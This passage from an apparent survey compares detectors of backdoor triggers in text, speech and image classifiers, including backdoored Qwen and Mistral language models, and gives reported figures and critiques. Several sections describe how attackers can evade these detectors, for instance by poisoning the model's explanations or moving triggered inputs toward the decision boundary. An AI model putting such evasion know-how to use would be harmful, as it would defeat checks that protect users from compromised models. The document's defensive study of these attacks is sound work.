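Yan and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. ParaFuzz averaged 90.1%, ONION 80.3%, STRIP-ViTA 36.3% and RAP 11.9%. Most of the backdoors in that average respond to inserted characters, words or phrases, and the differences between methods were larger for backdoors triggered by syntax or style. The table gives detection rates in percent for the three backdoors outside TrojAI.

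| Trigger and dataset | STRIP-ViTA | ONION | RAP | ParaFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, IMDB | 45.5 | 89.8 | 11.1 | 90.3 |
| Biblical style, SST-2 | 7.5 | 63.4 | 8.6 | 88.2 |
| Syntax, AG News | 6.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 66.0 |

ONION matched ParaFuzz on the rare-word trigger but detected almost none of the syntactic triggers, while ParaFuzz missed a third of them. ONION's 63.4% detection rate for biblical style is less useful because nearly half of its alarms on that dataset were false.

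On IMDB, 96.7% of the reviews ParaFuzz flagged contained a trigger, but so did about half of all the test reviews. These figures imply that it flagged about 3% of clean reviews. At that rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in the earlier example with 10 triggered inputs in 100,000.

A paraphraser can also treat the trigger as part of the message. ChatGPT turned a review containing the trigger phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience" into a remark that the book was mostly for fixing your conscience. An attacker could also use the paraphraser's own style as the trigger. Yan and colleagues argue, without an experiment, that defenders would notice this because paraphrasing clean texts from other classes would make the classifier assign them to the target class, and that switching to another paraphraser would solve the problem.

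### Successive edits: BBCaL

BBCaL, a detector by Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), makes a series of progressively edited versions of a text, known as counterfactuals, and scores the text by how consistently the classifier's label stays the same across them. Like ParaFuzz, it needs only the classifier's labels, but its many edits give a finer score than a single comparison.

Liu and Zou (2026) used BBCaL as a baseline in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, and it did badly. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model they had trained as a classifier, with four kinds of trigger on five datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 and was below 0.5 in 15 of the 20 combinations, so BBCaL usually ranked clean texts as more suspicious than triggered ones. Many texts also had the same score. When the cutoff was set so that at most 5% of clean texts could exceed it, BBCaL flagged no clean texts,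 and attacks succeeded as often as without a detector.

These results come from the designers of a competing method and from classifiers built on large language models, so they are weak evidence about how BBCaL performs on smaller, conventional classifiers. But they show that consistency under edits can differ between triggered and clean inputs in the opposite direction from the one expected, as TeCo's score did for one speech trigger.

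### Auditing a classifier through its explanations

A classifier built on a language model can return a short explanation with its label. Liu and Zou use this extra output to detect triggers without editing the text. Their main test, Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary of its answer, and measures how much of the summary comes from the input:

D(x) = 1 − max( G_words, G_clause )

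G_words is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. G_clause is the highest similarity between the summary and any one clause of the input, using a measure that gives distinctive words more weight. Suppose the model labels "The plot cf made no sense" positive. If the summary is "The plot made no sense", all its content words come from the input and D is 0. If the summary is "A moving performance", it shares no words with the input and D is 1.

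The reasoning is that an attacker who poisons only the labels does not teach the model to justify them from the text. In normal use, a defender would use 256 trusted texts to set a separate threshold for each predicted label. To compare the method with other detectors, Liu and Zou instead set the thresholds using the clean test texts, so that no detector flagged more than 5% of those texts.

They trained backdoors into the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using film reviews (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes), questions sorted by type (TREC), toxic comments (Jigsaw) and news topics (AG News). Before any filtering, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time on Qwen. The baselines included BBCaL, ONION and Chain-of-Scrutiny, which asks the model to reason about the input and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen on SST-2.

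| Detector | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Two rare words | Sentence fitted to the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| ONION | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.848 | 0.493 |
| BBCaL | 0.266 | 0.239 | 0.572 | 0.373 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 0.788 | 0.541 | 0.433 | 0.699 |

With Groundedness Drift, at most 1.9% of attacks on Qwen got through on the first four datasets, and at most 1.4% of those on Mistral did on any of the five. It never flagged more than 3.7% of clean texts. The clear exception was on AG News, where half of the attacks on Qwen that used a context-fitted sentence got through, compared with 1% of those on Mistral. Liu and Zou conclude that the result depends on how each model writes its explanations.

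The advantage disappears when the attacker also poisons the explanations. Groundedness Drift then had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.57 on Qwen and AG News, no better than chance overall. Liu and Zou added a second test, Unsupported Groundedness, for texts that pass the first. The model must label the text and quote up to two passages as evidence. It then classifies the quotes alone, separate pieces of the text, and the text without the quotes. The score rises if the quotes or the pieces get a different label from the first one, or if the text without the quotes keeps the first label.

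This raised the AUROC to 0.63–0.67, but at a false positive rate of 10%, 46–63% of attacks still succeeded. Checking a text can take up to 12 queries, and the check relies on the backdoored model itself. A quote can be genuine and still contain the trigger sentence. Liu and Zou recommend using the second test to select texts for human review and advise against using it to block texts automatically.

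Groundedness Drift also requires a classifier that can write explanations, so it cannot protect an ordinary BERT classifier. Because it compares words rather than meanings, an accurate summary in different words can look suspicious.

### Probing models that write free answers

BEAT (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that write answers instead of choosing from fixed labels. It joins each incoming text to a fixed probe and compares the distribution of the model's outputs with the distribution for the probe alone. A large difference suggests that the incoming text contains a trigger. The comparison has to cover whole distributions because a model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Because BEAT tests generated answers, its detection rates are not comparable with those of the classifier tests above.

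## Experiments on audio and across several kinds of data

Sound is easier to alter than text. A digital recording is a list of numbers that describe how air pressure changes over time, so a defender can add two recordings together to get both sounds at once. Blending, covering and brightening all have direct equivalents in audio, but only blending worked well when researchers tried them on speech classifiers, and it was much less effective against triggers that alter a whole recording.

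### Mixing in three media: STRIP-ViTA

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method on Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP, the blending test, to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA. It still looks for low average entropy, and only how it alters the input depends on the medium.

For images, STRIP-ViTA overlays another picture on the input. This picture can come from an unrelated collection. For example, traffic signs worked as overlays for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. For audio, it adds a randomly chosen clean recording to the input. For text, it replaces a random 70% of the words with the most distinctive words of another text, which are frequent in that text and rare elsewhere.

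If a classifier has only two classes, about half of the texts that supply replacement words belong to the class it has already predicted, so their words do little to change the prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore took all the replacement words for film reviews from the opposite class. At a false positive rate of 3%, this cut the share of triggered reviews that STRIP-ViTA missed from 10.3% to 2.05%.

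The experiments tested 28 backdoored networks on five datasets. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs missed in the main tests on text and audio. The audio task was to recognise spoken digits, and the trigger was a burst of noise. The audio figures leave out recordings on which the trigger did not work.

| Data and network | Missed at 3% false positives | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
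| Film reviews, recurrent | 2.05 | 7.10 | 19.9 |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent | 3.50 | 19.6 | 36.9 |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional | 0.15 | 6.10 | 13.1 |
| Spoken digits, network that reads the waveform | 3.55 | 5.35 | 8.05 |
| Spoken digits, network that reads a spectrogram | 5.45 | 7.75 | 9.25 |

Gao and colleagues report average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio, at a 3% false-positive rate. Both figures understate the average miss rate. The 1.1% is the mean of the two lower text results, and all three average 1.9%. The 3.55% comes from one of the two audio networks, and the mean of both is 4.5%. Stricter thresholds raise the miss rate much more for text than for audio.

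The text triggers were also unusually long, with seven words in 100-word reviews and ten in 150-word complaints. After STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of a review, about two of the seven trigger words remain on average, whereas a single trigger word would usually disappear. STRIP-ViTA missed more texts when the trigger had fewer words, which probably helps explain its poor results in Yang and colleagues' tests with one trigger word.

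On images, STRIP-ViTA made no errors with the four networks that its designers had trained. It missed 7.3% of triggered images, at a false positive rate of 3%, on a traffic-sign network that other researchers had published, where the trigger was a white square of two by two pixels. The paper nevertheless claims that errors on image tasks are always zero.

Speed is less of a problem, since ten mixes per recording were enough for spoken digits and raised the processing time from 1.58 to 2.56 milliseconds. Gao and colleagues leave source-specific triggers as an open problem for images, text and audio.

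### Mixing at a fixed ratio

Plain addition ignores loudness. A loud overlay can drown out a quiet recording, and a quiet overlay may hardly affect a loud one. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, a paper accepted for a 2024 conference, therefore scale the overlay p to the incoming recording x before adding it:

mixed recording = x + a · p, with a = √( Σx² / (10^(q/10) · Σp²) )

Each sum runs over all the numbers in a recording and measures its energy. The defender chooses q, the ratio of the input's energy to the scaled overlay's energy in decibels. At q = 10, the value used in the experiments, the scaled overlay always has a tenth of the input's energy. If x has an energy of 40 and p has 100, then a = √(40/1,000) = 0.2, and the scaled overlay has an energy of 0.2² × 100 = 4.

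Xin and Lv poisoned only 1% of the training recordings, and their triggers worked more than 99% of the time. They used spoken digits and spoken commands, two networks, and three triggers: random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a 6 kHz pulse that they call ultrasonic, although people can hear it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed at most 1.5% of triggered recordings in the convolutional network. In the other network, which adds recurrent layers and attention, it missed 2.9% to 16.1%. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of trigger, but all three triggers are sounds laid over the speech, which is the easiest case for a mixing test. The paper does not compare the fixed ratio with plain addition, so it does not show how much the fixed ratio helps.

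A second stage tries to repair the flagged recordings. A small network learns to silence the moments and frequencies at which the trigger is louder than the speech. The repair reduced attack success to below 10% in every case, and the classifier then correctly labelled 61–95% of the triggered recordings. Repair can also lower accuracy on clean recordings. In the worst case, where the trigger was random noise, accuracy on clean commands fell from 96.9% to 60.4%. Training the network also requires triggered recordings paired with clean ones, which a defender would first have to collect.

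### Distance to the decision boundary: MDTD

Each medium needs its own way of mixing inputs, but any classifier that takes numbers as input has a decision boundary, the border where gradually changing an input changes its label. In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) expect triggered inputs to lie farther from this boundary than clean ones, because a strong trigger makes the prediction hard to change. In a CIFAR-10 test with random noise, the average estimated distance was 0.015 for clean images and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 across six kinds of trigger.

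Computing the distance exactly is too slow, so MDTD estimates it with techniques for making adversarial examples. With white-box access, it takes one or several steps along the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the network's error fastest. For images, MDTD also has a black-box version that uses only the predicted labels.

MDTD measures the distance δ for up to 500 trusted inputs, computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and raises an alarm when

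|δ − μ| > k · σ

The defender uses the normal distribution to choose k for a given false positive rate. For a rate of 15%, k is 1.44. If the trusted distances had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the rule would flag any input with a distance above 0.158 or below 0.042. It therefore also flags inputs that are unusually close to the boundary, although the reasoning behind MDTD predicts only that triggered inputs are far from it.

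The table gives some results for the multi-step version. In the graph datasets, each input is a network of linked points, such as the atoms of a molecule, and the trigger is a small group of altered points.

| Data | Trigger | Detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blended pattern | 97.2 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | White square | 70.9 | 16.6 |
| Photographs of flowers | White square | 4.4 | 13.2 |
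| Molecules | Group of points | 96.3 | 12.9 |
| Scientific collaborations | Group of points | 100 | 0 |
| Spoken commands | Noise in place of part of the recording | about 83 | 22.4 |
| Spoken commands | Noise mixed into part of the recording | about 82 | 20.4 |

For audio, Rajabi and colleagues report the false positive rate and an F1 score of 0.80 or 0.81, which together determine the detection rates in the table. Their F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of clean inputs accepted. Yan and colleagues define F1 differently, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

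On the flower photographs, MDTD flagged clean images more often than images with a white square. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that white flowers make the square hard to distinguish from ordinary content. Detection can also depend on the number of steps. On a dataset of toxic and harmless molecules, the one-step version caught 25% of triggered inputs, while the multi-step version caught all of them.

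False alarms are the main weakness on audio. The defender set the threshold to flag 15% of clean recordings, but it flagged more than 20% of new ones. In the earlier example with 10 triggered inputs in 100,000, the detector would raise over 20,000 false alarms and about 8 correct alarms.

### What evading MDTD costs the attacker

Rajabi and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade MDTD only by making the classifier much less accurate. They first tested an attacker who makes the network more robust on clean inputs, so that these also lie far from the decision boundary. In the strongest version of this attack on CIFAR-10, MDTD's F1 score fell to between 0.42 and 0.85, but the classifier's accuracy on clean images fell to 40% or less, which any user would notice.

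A milder version of the attack reduced clean accuracy much less. For the blended pattern, the F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 while clean accuracy fell by only one percentage point. On spoken commands, the score for the trigger that replaces part of the recording fell from 0.80 to 0.69 with no loss of accuracy. Rajabi and colleagues acknowledge the audio result and attribute it to the wide variation in the length and loudness of recordings. In this scenario, the defender does not notice the change to the network and keeps the old threshold. A new threshold might restore detection, but the paper has no separate measurements for that case.

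The second attack moves triggered inputs closer to the boundary. With a white square as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.16, so it either caught few triggered images or flagged most clean ones. The attack's success rate also fell, from 97% to 71%. That may still be good enough for an attacker who can try more than once, though Rajabi and colleagues call such a loss impractical for the attacker.

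### STEP: mixing and mild distortion together

STRIP-ViTA and MDTD mainly check for predictions that are too stable. Wang and colleagues designed STEP to also detect fragile triggers, using only the labels the classifier returns. STEP tests every recording in two ways, which they call branches.

The first branch mixes the recording x with clean recordings rₙ and counts how often the label changes. For a share α of the original recording,

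b(α) = (1/N) Σₙ 1[ M(α·x + (1 − α)·rₙ) ≠ M(x) ]

M(x) is the label, and the bracket equals 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. STEP uses three values of α and five mixes for each, which gives three numbers between 0 and 1 that Wang and colleagues call the flip curve. A recording with a dominant trigger should have a curve close to zero.

The second branch applies 11 mild distortions and records for each whether the label changes (1) or not (0). The distortions include added noise, echo from a different room, echo removal, resampling, a filter that cuts high frequencies, and small speed changes. A recording is suspicious if its label changes under many of them. Together, the two branches require 26 extra queries per recording, which a defender can send as one batch.

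In an imaginary example, a speaker-recognition network wrongly assigns a recording with the room-echo trigger to speaker 40. Wang and colleagues do not publish their three values of α, so this example assumes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. At 0.7, one of the five mixes gets a different label, so b = 1/5 = 0.2. At 0.5, four do, so b = 0.8. At 0.3, all five do, so b = 1. Eight of the 11 distortions also change the label, because they disturb the echo that the backdoor responds to. The table compares these results with those of two other imaginary recordings.

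| Recording | Flip curve | Distortions that change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Room echo | 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 8 of 11 |
| Sine tone | 0, 0, 0.2 | 2 of 11 |
| Clean | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 1 of 11 |

The flip curve exposes the sine tone but makes the room echo look like clean speech, while the distortions do the reverse.

To turn these features into scores, STEP trains a one-class detector for each branch. Such a detector learns from clean speech alone which values are normal and gives unusual ones a high score. After rescaling both scores to lie between 0 and 1, STEP combines them:

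score = (1 − β) · distortion score + β · mixing score

β = (1/σ²_mix) / (1/σ²_mix + 1/σ²_dist)

The two σ² terms are the variances of the scores on clean recordings, so the branch whose scores vary less on clean speech gets more weight. Suppose the variances are 0.04 for mixing and 0.01 for distortion. Then β = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. If the room-echo recording scores 0.9 for distortion and 0.3 for mixing, its combined score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A clean recording that scores 0.1 for distortion and 0.3 for mixing gets 0.14. The defender uses trusted recordings to set the threshold.

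The formula needs no triggered examples, but a branch that is steady on clean speech may not be good at detecting triggers. In this example, the mixing branch can add at most 0.2 to the score, even if it is the only branch that detects the trigger.

### Results for seven speech triggers

The main test used a network that identifies 251 speakers from recordings of people reading English books. Wang and colleagues built seven backdoors into it. Each worked at least 95.8% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean recordings by at most about one percentage point. They compared STEP with four detectors from image research. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

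| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | NEO | TeCo | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97 | 50.05 | 48.91 | 8.82 | 99.97 |
| Environmental sound | 100.00 | 50.00 | 50.14 | 10.34 | 99.85 |
| Ultrasound | 99.97 | 49.99 | 47.27 | 85.36 | 100.00 |
| Raised pitch with a masking sound | 91.61 | 50.00 | 49.82 | 16.40 | 97.34 |
| Stylistic audio effects | 88.42 | 50.00 | 50.17 | 21.04 | 94.96 |
| Change of emotion | 76.56 | 50.01 | 50.16 | 13.02 | 97.65 |
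| Room echo | 76.23 | 50.01 | 50.44 | 4.77 | 95.67 |
| Average | 90.39 | 50.01 | 49.56 | 22.82 | 97.92 |

STEP's equal error rate averaged 4.54% across the seven triggers in the test, but it varied widely by type. It was between 0.06% and 0.51% for the three triggers that add a sound to the recording, and between 6.8% and 8.5% for the four that transform the speech. With the second type, a defender can expect STEP to flag about one in 13 clean recordings and miss about one in 13 triggered ones.

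STRIP was as good as STEP on triggers that add a sound, so STEP's advantage comes from triggers that transform the recording. Those triggers often stop working when the recording is mixed with another. When Wang and colleagues ran STEP's branches separately, the mixing branch had an AUROC of 56.6% for a change of emotion and 58.1% for room echo, while the distortion branch reached 94.4% and 94.0%. STRIP did better than the mixing branch on both triggers, probably because it uses the network's confidences while STEP uses only labels.

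Compared with distortion alone, combining the branches raised the equal error rate from 6.6% to 7.5% for room echo but lowered it from 17.5% to 0.5% for the sine tone.

### Why the other image detectors failed on speech

SCALE-UP multiplies all the values in an input and checks whether the label survives. Many speech systems first adjust every recording to a standard volume, which cancels the multiplication:

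(c · x) / volume(c · x) = (c · x) / (c · volume(x)) = x / volume(x)

The network therefore receives the same sound at every factor c, so the label never changes, and clean and triggered recordings get the same score. Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this explanation in a different speech system that does not adjust the volume, where SCALE-UP's AUROC rose above 98%. The trigger in that system was equivalent to a sine tone, so it is unknown whether SCALE-UP would also detect room echo or a change of emotion.

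NEO covers small regions of an input. The audio version replaced ten random 100-millisecond stretches with noise, which cannot remove a trigger that fills the whole recording. This explains why it failed on room echo, emotion and stylistic effects. But NEO also failed on the sine tone and the environmental sound, which Wang and colleagues describe as localised patterns. The search may have been too small, since ten random stretches can easily miss a short sound. The original image version of NEO tried up to 400 positions.

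TeCo usually ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to corruptions that damaged clean speech more than the triggers. STEP's distortion branch also adds noise and other acoustic changes, but it relies on them damaging triggers more than speech. The strength of a distortion may therefore matter as much as its type, because a mild one breaks a fragile trigger and leaves the speech recognisable, while a severe one can destroy the speech first. STEP's settings worked for these seven triggers, but a defender without triggered examples has no direct way to check whether they would work against another trigger.

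The comparison also favours STEP because its designers had to adapt SCALE-UP, NEO and TeCo to audio themselves, and other adaptations might work better.

### Other networks and tasks

Wang and colleagues kept all settings fixed and moved STEP to other networks, learning only the normal feature values anew from clean recordings.

| Network and task | AUROC (%) | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
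| x-vector, identifying speakers (main test) | 97.9 | 4.5 |
| ECAPA-TDNN, identifying speakers | 98.3 | 3.6 |
| x-vector, recognising commands | 97.5 | 4.4 |
| Convolutional, recognising commands | 92.6 | 10.6 |
| Recurrent, recognising commands | 91.5 | 11.7 |
| d-vector, verifying a speaker | 99.8 | 1.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results for the convolutional and recurrent networks to changing both the network and the task. But the x-vector network kept its performance on the same commands, so the network seems to matter more than the task. The system in the last row decides whether a speaker is who they claim to be. This is closer to how banks use speech, but the test covered only the trigger equivalent to a sine tone, which STEP also detected almost perfectly in the main test.

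STEP has no results for speech transcription systems. A transcript can change by a single word, so a defender would need to measure how much it changed rather than just whether it changed.

### Playing triggers through a loudspeaker

A trigger that works in an audio file may fail when the file is played aloud and recorded again. Wang and colleagues played triggered recordings in a meeting room and captured them with three phones. They used three triggers (sine tone, environmental sound and room echo), two tasks and ten recordings for each combination, giving 180 captured samples.

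All the triggers still worked on the speaker-recognition network. On the command network, the environmental sound worked every time, the sine tone in 90% of cases and the room echo in 93.3%. STEP flagged every sample on which the trigger had worked, about 175. Those samples come from only 60 recordings, each captured three times, so they are weaker evidence than 175 independent samples would be.

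All 180 samples contained triggers, so the false positive rate for speech played through a loudspeaker is unknown. Playback adds room echo and equipment distortion, which might make clean speech look unusual too. A detector that flagged everything played through a loudspeaker would have achieved the same perfect result.

Playback affects some triggers more than others. In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report a trigger based on tiny frequency-dependent delays. It worked more than 94% of the time in digital tests, but its success after playback and re-recording varied with the conditions and the network.

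### Low poisoning rates and triggers that resemble clean speech

Wang and colleagues placed triggers in 20% of the training recordings. A dishonest trainer can do this, but someone who can only add recordings to a public collection would normally control a much smaller share. Xin and Lv needed only 1% for triggers that add a sound, and mixing still detected most of them. Neither paper has results at a low rate for room echo, emotion or the other transformations, the triggers that set STEP apart from STRIP.

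The effect of a lower rate is hard to predict. A backdoor learned from few examples may respond more weakly, as Abad and colleagues found for triggers that cover the whole image. A weaker trigger should break more easily under distortion, which would help one of STEP's branches, but it should also survive mixing less often, which would hurt the other. The backdoor might also respond to a narrower or wider range of echoes than one learned from thousands of examples.

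Wang and colleagues have not tested their method against an adaptive attacker either. They argue that evading both branches is difficult because a trigger that survives distortion must be present throughout the signal, and such a trigger would tend to dominate a mixture and be detected there. Their argument assumes that the trigger leads to the same label whatever else the recording contains. With all-to-all and source-specific backdoors, mixing in another voice can change the label, as it does for clean speech. If such a trigger also tolerated mild noise and echo, both branches should classify the recording as normal.

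No independent test of STEP appears to have been published. Later tests of STRIP on images and RAP on text gave much worse results than the original tests, so STEP's figures are best read as its performance under conditions its designers chose.

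## Experiments that read activations inside the network

A detector with white-box access does not have to alter the input. It can run the network once, record the activations in one or more layers, and compare them with the activations that trusted inputs produce. The defender no longer has to guess which change will expose an unknown trigger, but does have to decide what to look for among thousands of activations. A trigger may show up in a few neurons, in the way neurons vary together, in the features that decide the label, or in the path that an input takes through the layers. (In text networks, attention drift is another internal sign.)

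### Rules about single neurons

The simplest sign is a neuron that exceeds a certain value whenever the trigger is present. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AntidoteRT*, search for such neurons automatically. They run images with known correct labels through the network and record the values in the last layer before the output. A decision-tree program then looks for thresholds that separate the correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones. With invented numbers, one of its rules might be:

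neuron 4 > 2.1 and neuron 9 ≤ 0.3 → the network wrongly answers "speed limit"

The trigger causes most mistakes in such a collection, so the rule that covers the most misclassified images should identify the target class. AntidoteRT keeps every rule for images misclassified as that class and flags any new input that satisfies at least one of them. The check adds about 0.07 seconds per image.

The method needs triggered images to learn from, which most defenders do not have. Usman and colleagues imagine a user who notices strange mistakes during testing and collects them. For handwritten digits, they combined 5,000 clean images with either 1,250 or 50 triggered ones (25% or 1% of the triggered images available for this step). The table gives percentages for this method and for STRIP, the blending test, with a white square trigger.

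| Data | Detected, 25% | False positives | Detected, 1% | False positives | Detected, STRIP | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.5 | 0.9 | 54.2 | 0.6 | 54.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 1.5 | 89.1 | 1.7 |
| Traffic signs | 95.4 | 0.5 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Usman and colleagues write that AntidoteRT still beats STRIP on MNIST when given 1% of the triggered images, but the two detection rates are practically identical. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught more triggers than AntidoteRT without any examples. STRIP failed completely on traffic signs, which conflicts with the clear separation its designers found on the same kind of image.

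When the trigger gave each photograph the look of a sunset, AntidoteRT caught 88.3% of the triggered images with 2.8% false positives, while STRIP caught none. But AntidoteRT's rules describe the trigger in the examples, and there is no reason to expect them to fit a second trigger in the same network.

AntidoteRT also tries to repair flagged images by blacking out the pixels that matter most to the wrong label. This gave the correct label for 93.5% of triggered traffic signs but only 4.6% of the sunset images, which have no small region to black out.

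### Which features get credit for the label

A defender without triggered examples can ask which features the network relied on. An attribution method gives each feature a share of the credit for the label. One such method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline b, such as a black image:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F( b + α(x − b) ) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output for the predicted label. The integral averages how strongly F responds to feature i along the path from the baseline to the input. If F were 3x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero and an input of (2, 1), the attributions would be 6 and 1. The features can be pixels or the activations of a later layer.

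*MISA* presents a detector that looks for misattributions, meaning attributions that differ from those of clean images. It uses a related method called DeepSHAP and works in three stages:

1. Compute the attributions for the predicted label.
2. Pass them to a one-class detector trained on the attributions of clean images. If they look normal, stop.
3. Take the features whose attributions exceed the mean by more than two standard deviations. Transplant them into 100 clean images from other classes, and raise an alarm if at least half of those images receive the suspect label.

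The second stage is deliberately oversensitive and flags about 70% of clean images, so the third stage has to remove most of the false alarms. The transplant changes activations, so the method does more than read them. The detector starts with the pixels and moves on to the next layer whenever it finds nothing. The table compares the results, in percent, for pixels and intermediate layers.

| Trigger | Detected, pixels | False positives | Detected, intermediate layers | False positives |
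|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6 | 2.9 | 99.4 | 12.1 |
| Patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3 | 2.2 | 94.0 | 13.1 |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8 | 1.6 | 97.6 | 13.4 |
| Photo filter | 0.3 | 0.6 | 94.0 | 15.4 |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 9.3 |

A photo filter used as a trigger changes every pixel a little, so no group of pixels stands out. Further into the network, a few activations apparently respond to the filter, and copying them into the network's processing of other images carries over the filter's effect. Detection depends heavily on which layer is read. In 23 traffic-sign networks, reading layer 12 detected 98.9% of triggered images, while reading layer 20 detected only 0.2%. A defender who does not know which layer to use has to try them all, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

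Across all the backdoored networks, the detector's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for STRIP. At its default threshold it caught about 97% of images with fixed triggers, but it also flagged 15.5% of clean ones. In the earlier example with 10 triggered inputs in 100,000, that would mean about 15,500 false alarms. STRIP's reported detection rates are much lower, but its threshold was set for a target of 1% false positives, so the AUROCs are the fairer comparison. The detector also takes about 91 times as long as the classification itself.

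Attributions improved detection over activations alone. The same one-class detector flagged 75.8% of triggered traffic-sign images and 100% of clean ones when it received the last layer's raw activations. A detector that reads raw activations therefore needs a better measure of what is unusual.

### Mahalanobis distance

Checking whether each neuron stays within its normal range is not enough, because two ordinary values can form an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account:

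D(x) = √( (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) )

The vector h(x) contains one layer's activations on input x, and μ is their average over the trusted inputs. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each neuron varies and how closely each pair of neurons varies together.

For example, two neurons might each have a mean activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together.

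| Input | Activations | Straight-line distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 and 7 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| B | 6 and 4 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

Each activation of input B is only one standard deviation from its mean, but one neuron is high while the other is low, which rarely happens on trusted inputs. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 11% of clean inputs lie at least as far out as A, but only 0.7% lie at least as far out as B. Xian and colleagues use an adjusted version of this squared distance as their score.

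Activations often do not follow the assumed normal distribution. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, tested a network with an input-specific backdoor and found that about 60% of the features in its activations were not normally distributed. They also prove that SCAn, an earlier detector, in effect computes a weighted Mahalanobis distance between clean and triggered inputs of the same class. That works only if the two groups have different averages, and input-specific triggers make the averages much more alike. SCAn also needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable, by which time an attacker could have got past a face-recognition lock dozens of times.

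### Beatrix: where features occur together

Ma and colleagues look for differences that remain when the averages are similar. A convolutional layer produces a set of channels, each of which is a grid showing where in the image one feature occurs. Their detector, Beatrix, multiplies every pair of channels position by position and adds up the products. The results form a Gram matrix:

G = v vᵀ

Each row of v is one channel. Suppose a channel for red areas has the values 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and a channel for edges has 2, 1 and 0. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 1·2 + 0·1 + 2·0 = 2. If a trigger changes the edge channel to 0, 1 and 2, its average and spread stay the same, but the entry rises to 4 because both features are now strongest in the same place.

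Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which raise the activations to a power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of the result. These give more weight to strong activations. Orders 1 to 4 were enough.

For each entry, the defender computes the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median, over clean images of the predicted class. The normal range extends ten MADs to either side of the median. With a median of 2 and a MAD of 0.1, it runs from 1 to 3. An entry of 4 exceeds the upper limit by a third of that limit, so its deviation is 0.33. Any entry within the range has a deviation of 0. The suspicion score is the average deviation over all entries. Medians suit small samples because a few odd images hardly move them, and the main tests used only 30 clean images per class.

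Ma and colleagues tested the detectors on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per dataset. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report for CIFAR-10. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector | Fixed trigger, detected | False positives | Input-specific trigger, detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 87.8 | 3.6 | 20.9 | 26.7 |
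| SCAn | 91.0 | 3.6 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| Beatrix | 97.2 | 2.9 | 99.0 | 4.8 |

Against the input-specific trigger, STRIP and SCAn flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. SentiNet, which cuts out the decisive region and pastes it onto other images, caught no triggered images. For single images, Beatrix had an F1 score of 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on traffic signs. The 91.1% F1 score in the paper's summary measures how well Beatrix identifies the target class from many accumulated inputs.

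Results were weaker for text and audio. In a BERT classifier for toxic comments, Beatrix caught 89.8% of texts in which look-alike characters replaced some of the letters, at a false positive rate of 5%. When the trigger was a machine-written sentence at the end of the comment, it caught 75.2%. It caught 77.5% of spoken commands that contained a short burst of noise, again at a false positive rate of 5%. Mixing was tested on different networks, but it detected a larger share of similar noise triggers at lower false positive rates, so reading activations has no general advantage over changing the input.

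### TED: the path through the layers

*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a backdoor designed to defeat detectors that rely on distances. The backdoor is source-specific and input-specific, so the network still needs the ordinary features of the source class, and triggered images produce activations much like those of clean images. Mo and colleagues report that existing detectors, including Beatrix, could not effectively separate triggered images from clean ones.

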